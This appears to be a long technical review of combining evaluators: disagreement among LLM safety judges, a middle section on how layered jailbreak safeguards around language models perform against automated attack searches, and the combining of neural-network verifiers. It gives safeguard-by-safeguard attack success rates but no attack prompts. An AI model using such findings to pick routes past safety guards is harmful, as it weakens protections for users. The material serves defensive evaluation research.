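The judges often disagreed. Across 275,966 graded responses, all three gave the same label only 22.4% of the time, and pairs of judges agreed 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2% of the time. So about 72% of the labels rested on a two-to-one vote. In the remaining 6% or so, all three judges gave different labels, and a fixed priority based on judge size decided the result. By comparison, three judges tossing coins between two labels would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the comparison isn't exact because some responses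 evidently received three different labels.

When the judges graded by majority vote, the change improved the average safety score of eight small Llama models by 8.5 points. When Han and Takahashi regraded the same responses with each judge alone, the small models' average score got worse under at least one judge. A group of larger Llama models, which had improved by only 1.3 points under the majority vote, also got worse when the mid-sized judge graded alone.

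Ordinary inaccuracy can't easily explain such a reversal. Let u be the true share of unsafe responses, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge will report an unsafe share of

d·u + f·(1 − u) = f + (d − f)·u.

If d and f stay the same after the change and d exceeds f, a fall in u lowers the reported share, apart from chance variation. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a real fall from 50% to 45% is reported as a fall from 50% to 47%, which understates the improvement but has the right direction. Now suppose the change also affects how the model writes, so that the judge mislabels more harmless responses as unsafe and f rises to 0.3. The reported share then rises from 50% to 52.5%, although the model has become safer.

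A reversal therefore suggests either that the effect is too small to measure or that at least one judge treats the two sets of responses differently. A majority vote corrects for that difference in treatment only if the other judges aren't affected by the new style in the same way. Han and Takahashi conclude that a single judge can't replace the committee, which seems right. But their evidence also shows that the result depends on which judges are on the committee, so they treat the sizes of their improvements as indicative only.

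Other results suggest that adding votes from the same model achieves little. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared the average accuracy of several ways of grading responses across eight safety datasets. In the voting systems, several agents based on the same model each judged the response.

| Grading method | Llama-3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| One judge with a standard prompt | 0.63 | 0.83 |
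| One judge prompted to reason | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Several voting agents | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With Llama, a better prompt improved average accuracy by 23 points, and voting added nothing to that. The effect of voting varied by dataset. With Llama, for example, it raised accuracy by five points on SafeRLHF and lowered it by two on AdvBenchM, a set of only 50 responses. Every agent in a panel used the same model, so the comparison doesn't show that panels of different models are useless.

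A unanimous label can still be wrong. In the test of nine judges, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were false. Han and Takahashi found suspicious majority labels in their own data, including responses that the panel counted as successful attacks although they opened with an apology and a refusal. Some of these labels may be correct, because the responses may have gone on to give harmful help.

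Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared systems using verdicts from a panel of judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis had ignored the judges' shared errors. They recommend setting aside a small number of trusted examples and using them to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. They also recommend using those examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new data, since choosing it afterwards would let researchers pick whichever method gave the result they wanted.

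The trusted labels usually have to come from people, but Ghanem argues that a reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first becomes more likely to repeat its mistakes. He recommends that reviewers record their own label first, citing research in which people relied less on the machine's answer when they were asked to form a judgement before seeing it.

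## How layered safeguards for language models perform when tested together

Most of the evidence on shared errors so far comes from computer programs, exam questions and panels of judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for shared errors in a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because one can't tell whether two safeguards fail together if neither ever fails.

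For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search tried to find a prompt that would make the model comply despite a safeguard. The search had access to the safeguard under test and ran three times per request with different random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers also counted how many of 100 harmless prompts on matching subjects went unanswered.

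| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with passages to which the protected model gives a low probability | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
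| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer, using 8 billion parameters | 3% | 26% |

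The guard model stopped nearly every attack, and the perturbation aggregator stopped a few. The other five made no measurable difference. Some of them work well against easier attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one fixed, published attack, and the middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were plainly worded. But neither blocked any of the final prompts that the search developed against it on Vicuna.

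### Three ways to measure failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main argument is that "these safeguards fail together" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own experiment:

- **Shared vulnerability:** When a search attacks each safeguard separately, does it succeed on the same behaviours?
- **Joint failure:** When two safeguards receive the same prompt, do both let it through?
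- **Stack failure:** When a search attacks the assembled stack, how often does it succeed?

Suppose a search gets past safeguard X on 70 of 100 behaviours and past safeguard Y on the same 70, using different prompts against each. Y may add protection to X despite this overlap, because it might have blocked every prompt that got past X. No tested prompt would then get past both safeguards. The pair could still be unsafe, because a search against both at once might find prompts that neither separate search tried.

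The formula for the joint miss rate assumes that both detectors examine the same input, so it applies only to joint failure. Attacking each safeguard separately measures shared vulnerability, so the resulting correlation should not be used in the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their study confused the two.

### How much correlation appears without any safeguards

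Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlation between the behaviours on which each safeguard failed ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations may not reflect shared blind spots, because when the researchers ran the search three times against the unprotected model, the results had an average correlation of 0.620. Some behaviours are easier to get from Vicuna than others, so two runs tend to succeed on the same ones even without a safeguard.

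Five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.620, but the highest was only 0.026 above it. The experiment can't distinguish a difference that small from chance, because the three control estimates ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the correlation comes from the difficulty of the behaviours. They measured difficulty by how often the search succeeded on each behaviour with no safeguard present. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. In a statistical model that treats difficulty as a hidden quantity, difficulty accounts for 83% of the correlation. The remaining 0.171 may also partly reflect difficulty, because three runs per behaviour give only a rough measure of it.

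The correlations were not near zero, so these results do not show that the safeguards fail independently. They also do not show that the safeguards' mechanisms share a flaw, because the correlation was about as high with no safeguards at all. The intervals are wide enough that a modest shared flaw could still exist. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding one, because most of the safeguards blocked so little. A search against a safeguard that blocks nothing is in effect another search against the unprotected model, so its results should resemble the control.

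The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values aren't evidence of useful diversity. If one safeguard fails on 3% of attempts and another on 72%, their correlation can't exceed about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.110, about the maximum possible, so nearly every attack that succeeded against the guard involved a behaviour on which the filter also failed.

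### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

To measure how often the safeguards failed together, the researchers ran every safeguard on each of the 800 final prompts from one round of searches. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

The filter and the early-layer probe therefore had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had detected anything, but a developer who saw only the correlation might conclude that they detect the same thing. The researchers avoided this mistake by also running the unprotected model on the 800 prompts. Each safeguard also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model, because both passed on its answers unchanged.

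A safeguard can block many prompts and still add little protection, which its correlation with the unprotected model can also show. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model of similar size that refuses far more requests. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost none of them would have succeeded without it, so its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation was 0.520, so it stopped a fair number of attacks that would have succeeded.

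The researchers ran only one round of searches to get these joint-failure results, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between rounds.

### What got through the assembled stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that a stack of them will fail only on the behaviours where they all failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of searches against the assembled stacks on Vicuna.

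| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best member alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

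The prediction can't be tested on the full stack, because the search succeeded against it on only 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 against the guard model alone. Against the other five stacks, more attacks succeeded than predicted, and the differences are statistically significant. None of the four pairs blocked more attacks than its better member alone. The six-member stack let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the perturbation aggregator alone, which is less than half the improvement predicted from the separate tests. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the 95% intervals overlap (51% to 62% and 59% to 70%).

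Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the members. Luck in the searches could explain it just as well. Consider two safeguards that do nothing at all. Separate searches against them would each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a correlation of 0.62. Both would succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of behaviours, so the developer would predict that 67% of attacks get through the pair. A search against the pair would actually succeed 74% of the time. The gap is 7 points, and the gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. The prediction is too low because it counts a behaviour as protected if either search happened to fail on it. The error grows with the number of members, because six separate searches give six chances for one to fail by luck.

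Either way, combining the results of separate searches makes a stack of safeguards look stronger than it is. The only way to learn how well the stack resists a search is to run one against the whole stack.

### Harmless requests that the stack refused

Interactions between safeguards show up much more clearly on harmless prompts, which involve no search and so leave no room for luck in searching to affect the result. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The number was the same in all three rounds.

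The stack can refuse more than its members because two of them change how the model answers. The refusal-priming prompt adds instructions to the conversation, and the perturbation aggregator then runs the model on altered copies of the prompt with those instructions in place. With both changes, the model may refuse a request that it would answer under either one alone. The OR rule relies on each member's verdict staying the same when other members are present, which isn't true here.

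On a harder set of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring excessive refusals, the stack refused 398 (99.5%). The predicted rate, based on separate tests of the safeguards, was 90%. The unprotected model refused 16%.

The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced the share of attacks let through to 2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 83%. Without the guard model, the six let through 57% of attacks and refused 82% of harmless prompts. On this evidence, neither stack is worth deploying.

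Some safeguards may be inherently bad additions. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues distinguish defences that make a model refuse more of everything from defences that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal-priming prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test mostly had the first effect, raising refusals of harmless prompts from 8% to 39% without reducing the success of the search.

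Stacking safeguards can also introduce ordinary software bugs. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tests four defences for the stored memory of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one defence lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. They fixed the bug before their reported runs, but warn that a failure that didn't cause a crash could have been mistaken for a valid result.

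### A different search changes the ranking

All the attack results above come from one search method, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a different search method that tried only 24. It was less successful against the unprotected model and six of the seven safeguards, but more successful against the guard model.

| Safeguard | Large search succeeded | Small search succeeded |
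|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard's failure rate rose from 3% under the large search to 19% under the small one, and the 95% intervals (1.6% to 5.6% and 15.0% to 23.8%) do not overlap. Extra effort can't explain the rise, because the small search tried a thirtieth as many prompts. The refusal-priming prompt went from useless under the large search to best under the small one. A developer who used only the large search would have kept the guard and discarded the priming prompt, while one who used only the small search might have done the reverse.

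Both searches led to the same conclusion about correlation. Two runs of the small search against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.296, and no pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.030. However, the assembled results all come from the large search. The full stack's 2% failure rate depends heavily on the guard, so the rate may be much higher for other kinds of attack.

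Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of a stack's strength or diversity applies to a particular combination of stack, attacker and protected model. For example, the perturbation aggregator reduced the success of attacks on Vicuna but not on Llama-2, even though the prompts were identical.

### Where the measurements stop working

The Llama-2 results also show why strong safeguards are hard to study this way. The large search succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours with no safeguard present. With so few successes, the correlation between two unprotected runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely to serve as a control. After the first two runs, the control was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run revealed the variation, so that conclusion no longer held.

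Other comparisons failed at the opposite extreme. Even without safeguards, Llama-2 refused half of the matched harmless prompts. The full stack refused all of them, as predicted from the separate tests. None of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded, but a search with a larger budget might have found one that did.

In the one comparison that worked on Llama-2, separate tests again overestimated the safeguards' combined protection. Together, the six safeguards without the guard model let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. The best of the six, the refusal-priming prompt, let through 5.3% on its own.

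The grading was noisy. When the researchers sent the grader the same text twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. It also refused to grade 240 of about 8,000 answers. Counting those refusals as failures would have lowered the attack success rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards, so the researchers sent the 240 answers to a different grader, which judged 167 harmful.

One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, concentrating on answers that were difficult for the grader. On the 341 where the grader's repeated verdicts had conflicted, the human labels matched its majority verdict no more often than chance. The researcher judged 494 of the 618 answers harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than reported. Using the human labels where they existed changed the control correlation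 only from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair without the guard had a higher correlation. The grading noise therefore does not undermine the main conclusion about correlation, or a difference as large as 3% against 74%, but it matters for comparisons among the weaker safeguards.

Both models are small and date from 2023, and every attack was a single prompt. The study does not cover long conversations or newer models whose developers have tuned the safeguards to work together.

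### Tests on newer models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, make a more favourable case for stacking. They tested 15 defences and many combinations of them against attacks chosen from a set of 19. The combinations use the OR rule, which lets any guard block a request, so they are not cascades despite the framework's name. Luo and Han discarded combinations that degraded the model's ordinary answers too much and recommended three of the rest. They then tested these three on two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones.

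| Combination | Fall in attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Fall in attack success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the prompt, one change to the prompt, three guards on the answer | 100% | 96% | 8% on both |
| Two guards on the prompt, two on the answer | 92% | 96% | 7% to 8% |
| Two guards on the prompt | 90% | 85% | 1% on both |

Neither model refused any of the harmless prompts without the defences. With Luo and Han's stacks, the refusal rates were 1% to 8%, far below the 83% in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, so a stack doesn't have to refuse most harmless requests. Luo and Han selected their stacks, which consist mostly of guard models, partly for how well they preserved ordinary answers. They also used different harmless prompts from Alotaibi and Ahmed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the stacks themselves.

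The figures for attacks are harder to trust. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on unprotected models and did not adapt them to the defences. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that work against particular defences, and the small search's success against the guard model shows how much such attacks can matter. They also picked the best defences at each stage before combining them, so they may have missed better combinations of defences that perform only moderately well alone.

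The researchers did not test the most capable models. In pilot runs, attacks on these models almost never succeeded, so defences could not have lowered the success rate much. Providers may also tighten the safeguards on accounts that repeatedly break their rules, which can change a model's behaviour in the middle of an experiment.

### Rules and language models as joint members

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, asked whether safeguards of very different kinds share fewer errors. In the study, a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges check actions proposed by AI agents that can run commands or change files. Yang ran all five safeguards on the same 560 actions, all of which they should have blocked, so the test measures how often they fail together.

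The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would get past both if their errors were independent, but 5.2% did.

Yang expresses such results as the number of independent members that a stack is worth. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the members' own miss rates, this number is

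ln P / ln g.

The ratio of logarithms is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 = 1.3 for the two judges and about 2.1 for the rules and the judge. Two judges from different vendors performed barely better than two from the same vendor.

When a group of three language-model judges missed an action, the rules caught it more often than a fourth judge did. Summed over the four possible groups of three, the rules caught 86 missed actions and the fourth judge caught 22. This is some of the best evidence that a simple check of a different kind can add more than another language model.

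But the main test favoured the rules, which come from the same project as the test actions. Their developers had tuned them on some of these actions and patched them after seeing others. On a set of actions they had not been tuned for, the rules missed 52.9%. On another team's collection of risky commands, every member missed most cases, and the errors of paired rules and judges were about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang therefore reports that the main test detected no correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, but does not claim that they are independent.

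Improving one member may also not improve the stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but the judges were already catching every additional action the new rules caught, so the stack missed as many actions as before.

### Making the results comparable

These studies can't yet confirm or refute one another, because they measure different things. Yang had every member check the same actions but did not search for ways past them. Luo and Han tested assembled stacks against attacks that did not adapt. Anthropic's red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ used adaptive human attackers against a much larger system but did not repeat the attacks without safeguards. Yang also compares the judges' correlations with those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. That version lacked a sound control because some of its searches shared random choices.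 The revised version shows that correlations of that size can appear without any safeguards.

A proper replication on a larger system would need to run the unprotected model alongside every safeguard, repeat each search at least three times, and use more than one kind of search. It would also need to attack the assembled stack and send harmless prompts through it. The replication should state how it counts requests for human review, because one judge in Yang's study often returned these instead of a verdict. Its miss rate was 1.4% if they counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. Researchers should also record which model version produced each verdict, because a provider answered 50 of Yang's 112 batches of requests with a different version from the one requested, usually without warning.

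Detecting whether strong safeguards tend to fail together would still require far more attempts than these studies made. Suppose two safeguards each let through 1% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5. Both would fail on about 0.5% of attacks, fifty times the rate for independent failures, but 300 unrelated attempts would have about a 22% chance of producing no joint failure. With 3,000 attempts, the expected number of joint failures would be about 15, compared with 0.3 if the safeguards were independent, so the difference would be easy to detect.

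## Combining verification tools, tests and operating data

A verifier can sometimes prove a property of a network without sampling inputs, whereas testing strong safeguards together takes thousands of attempts. Developers can run several verifiers on the same network and combine proofs with test results and records of the system in use. Anyone can check some of this evidence directly, but the rest depends on trusting the tool that produced it, so the rules for merging detectors' verdicts are poorly suited to combining it.

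### Why a proof is not a vote

Suppose five verifiers check the claim that no slight change in brightness will stop a network from recognising a particular stop sign. Four report a proof, and the fifth returns a slightly darker image as a counterexample. A majority vote would accept the claim, but anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on the darker image. If the network misreads it and the change is within the permitted range, the claim is false and the other four verifiers are wrong. Otherwise, the counterexample is invalid and the fifth verifier's result should be disregarded.

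Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 45 traffic-sign recognition problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 36 of the problems, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No other tool solved any. α,β-CROWN was therefore the only tool to find counterexamples for at least 13 problems, and a rule that required two tools to agree would have ignored those counterexamples.

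A reported proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a proof of a false property. Many verification algorithms are sound in theory, but Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between theory and the actual programs, which use floating-point arithmetic and therefore round numbers. A second proof from another verifier gives some reassurance, but less if the two verifiers share methods or code. For example, SuperSimple, a basic tool in the competition, computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN.

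A timeout is not evidence of safety. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 properties, 900 of them true, with these results:

| | Reports a proof | Finds a counterexample | Times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True properties | 720 | 0 | 180 |
| False properties | 1 | 80 | 19 |

After a reported proof, the chance that the property is true is 720/721, or 99.9%. After a timeout it is 180/199, or about 90%, roughly the same as before the verifier ran. If the verifier could prove 882 of the 900 true properties, a timeout would lower the chance to about 49%, because only 18 of the 37 timeouts would involve true properties.

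### Portfolios, selection and cooperation

A portfolio runs several verifiers on the same problem and takes the first answer. Suppose verifier V solves 70 of 100 problems and verifier W solves 60, including 45 that both solve. Then V alone solves 25 and W alone solves 15, so together they solve 70 + 60 − 45 = 85.

Using both tools takes more computation. Running both on all 100 problems takes 200 runs instead of 100. Running W only on the 30 problems that V left unsolved takes 130 runs, but the answers to those problems arrive later. If the total computing time is fixed, each tool gets less time and may solve fewer problems than it would alone.

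A portfolio is also unsound if any member is, because it accepts a proof from any of them. A cautious developer could accept a proof only if both V and W report one, but would then settle at most the 45 problems that both can solve. A counterexample that passes a check doesn't need confirmation from a second tool, so the developer can sensibly accept it and decide separately how much support a proof needs.

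Selection means predicting which verifier will do best on a problem and running only that one. A perfect selector would solve all 85 solvable problems with 100 runs. The choice matters only on the 40 problems that exactly one tool can solve. Always choosing V solves 25 of these, so a selector must choose correctly on more than 62.5% of them to do better. A bad choice wastes time but can't cause a false property to be accepted as true, which makes selecting a verifier safer than selecting a detector.

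Cooperation means passing partial results from one method to another. Networks are usually hard to verify because of their ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A neuron whose input might have either sign creates two cases, so 20 such neurons can create 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If a fast method can prove that 15 of them always have inputs of one sign, a slower, more exact method has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations left to check. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN works much like this, passing tight bounds from its fast method to an exact solver. The proof depends on both methods being correct, because one wrong bound could make the solver skip the case that contains a counterexample.

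### How much verifiers complement each other

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers. For each classifier, they took 100 images and checked whether any pixel change up to a fixed size could alter the classifier's answer. They used the tools' default settings and allowed an hour per problem.

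They tested pairs of tools at roughly equal cost by giving each member half an hour. Each test had 2,500 problems.

| Images | Stronger tool alone | Weaker tool alone | Both, half the time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | VeriNet: 1,799 | nnenum: 1,754 | 1,817 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | Neurify: 915 | VeriNet: 841 | 963 |

The pairs did better without extra computing time, but only by 1% and 5%. The totals for the photographs were low partly because each of the five verifiers that run on ordinary processors failed on at least 1,400 of those problems, with errors that mostly concerned the network's structure or had no stated cause. Verifiers therefore appear to complement each other partly because they accept different file formats and network types.

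König and colleagues also measured what each tool contributes to a portfolio. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of problems that would go unsolved without it, which is 25 for V and 15 for W in the example. The Shapley value averages a tool's contribution over every order of adding the tools. V adds 70 problems if added first and 25 if added second, so its Shapley value is 47.5. W's is 37.5, and the two values add up to the 85 problems the tools solve together.

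These measures can rank tools very differently from a plain count of problems solved, so a developer who chooses a portfolio by count alone can misjudge what each tool adds. On the digits, Neurify solved 871 problems, fewer than half as many as VeriNet, yet it had the largest marginal contribution of the five verifiers. Among three verifiers that use graphics processors, β-CROWN solved the most digit problems (2,247) but had a marginal contribution of almost zero, because at least one of the other two solved nearly every problem it did.

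König and colleagues concluded that no verifier was best on every kind of problem. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presented a framework for running verifiers as a portfolio. The tools have changed a good deal since these studies, and the 2026 competition provides more current evidence.

### The 2026 competition

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Each team could choose among machines of similar cost. The table shows how many problems five of the 13 tools each solved, by proof or counterexample, on some of the benchmarks. A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result, usually because the tool wasn't entered or timed out on every problem.

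| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 178 |
| Sentence classification (SafeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 724 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 49 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | – |
| Stability of controllers (LSNC-ReLU) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |
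| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | 200 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,679 | 2,637 | 1,558 |

α,β-CROWN had the highest score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks and solved 94% of all problems, so a portfolio of all 13 tools could have solved at most 209 more. The published counts show that the portfolio would have solved at least 78 more, 77 of them through ACT's extra proofs on ViT. The gain may be larger than 78, since two tools with similar totals on a benchmark may have solved different problems.

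This doesn't refute König and colleagues, who wanted to know what an ordinary user would get. Competitors see the benchmarks in advance, propose many of them and can tune their tools to them. The competition also shows large differences lower in the ranking. The tool nnenum solved every problem in two benchmarks but only 22 of 180 in another, where the best tools solved 152. A developer who uses nnenum has a lot to gain from adding almost any of the leading tools, but adding nnenum to α,β-CROWN would probably help little.

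### How the competition settles disagreements

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must prove it with a counterexample. The organisers run the network on that counterexample with a fixed version of standard software, ignoring any output the tool supplied. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that reported a proof are wrong. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero for a timeout.

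Rounding complicates the check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the property's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting a slightly looser version of it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted range. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but its counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof.

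Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this seems to have happened in a secondary-track benchmark of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each, with no penalties. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one problem earned credit as both proved and refuted. The tolerance rule probably explains this. Such a property is too close to its limit for a safety engineer to rely on, whichever tool is right.

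The larger weakness is that nobody can detect a false proof unless a tool finds a counterexample. On four benchmarks, including ViT, no tool found one. A program that did no analysis and reported every property as proved would have come first or joint first on all four. ACT's 200 proofs on ViT may be genuine, but ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and the organisers judged ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks wrong.

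The competition also counted some test results as proofs. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and if it finds none, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited it with 204 of them. They may all be correct, but a developer who combines tools should record them as test results.

The penalties expose many errors. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the SafeNLP problems but scored nothing on that benchmark because the organisers judged another 86 of its answers wrong. Agate had 955 wrong answers, at least partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, had no wrong answers in the main track. These counts don't measure soundness alone, because a wrong answer can be an invalid or missing counterexample as well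 as a false proof.

In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verification tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier, and confirming a proof would become nearly as easy as confirming a counterexample.

### Problems with known answers

Another way to test verifiers is to build problems whose correct results are known in advance. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) used a system called VeriStress-GT to generate 225 problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees that no permitted change to the input alters the network's answer.

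One construction uses pairs of ReLU neurons that receive the same signal s, with a slightly larger constant added for one of them. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, and the neurons output max(0, s + 0.1) and max(0, s). The first output is never smaller than the second. But a verifier that bounds each neuron separately computes a minimum of 0 for the first and a maximum of 1 for the second, so it can prove only that the first output minus the second is at least −1. If the network's answer is safe whenever this difference is above −0.05, the answer is always safe, but the verifier needs a more careful analysis to prove it.

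Another way to construct a problem is to calculate the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. The property is true by a narrow margin if the problem limits changes to just below that size, and false if the limit is just above it.

The table shows how many of the 225 true properties each of five verifiers proved within ten minutes.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
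|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons, at least one always active | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Just below the smallest harmful change | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Paired neurons with different constants | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Attention with one dominant input | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four other constructions | 94 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 67 | 50 |
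| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

A portfolio helps more here, since taking the best tool for each construction gives at least 202 proofs, compared with 193 for α,β-CROWN alone. NeuralSAT and nnenum both beat α,β-CROWN on the narrow-margin problems, although they ranked well below it in the competition. Some of the zeros only mean that a tool can't process that type of network. Troxell and colleagues also ran every tool on ordinary processors, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it is designed to use graphics processors.

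Comparison with the known answers also showed that several verifiers reported true properties as false, often because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when Troxell and colleagues allowed changes up to 99.9% of the size of the smallest harmful change. Checking the reported counterexamples should catch many of these errors.

A separate test on properties known to be false revealed a more dangerous error. A widely used verifier reported proofs for some of them because of a bug in how it handled properties made up of several alternatives. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 225 true properties could not have revealed it, because a program that always reported a proof would have scored 225 out of 225. A test of soundness has to include false properties, preferably ones whose counterexamples are hard to find.

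According to Troxell and colleagues, the 2025 competition used majority voting when verifiers disagreed because of numerical tolerances. Their results show that this is risky because several tools can make the same rounding error on the same problem.

### Arguments with several legs

Even a sound proof proves only the property that someone wrote down. To claim that a whole system is acceptably safe, engineers usually combine the proof with other evidence, such as tests and operating records. This is called a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is a separate line of reasoning for the same claim. Engineers hope that one leg will hold if another fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, analyzed such arguments using the mathematics of diverse programs.

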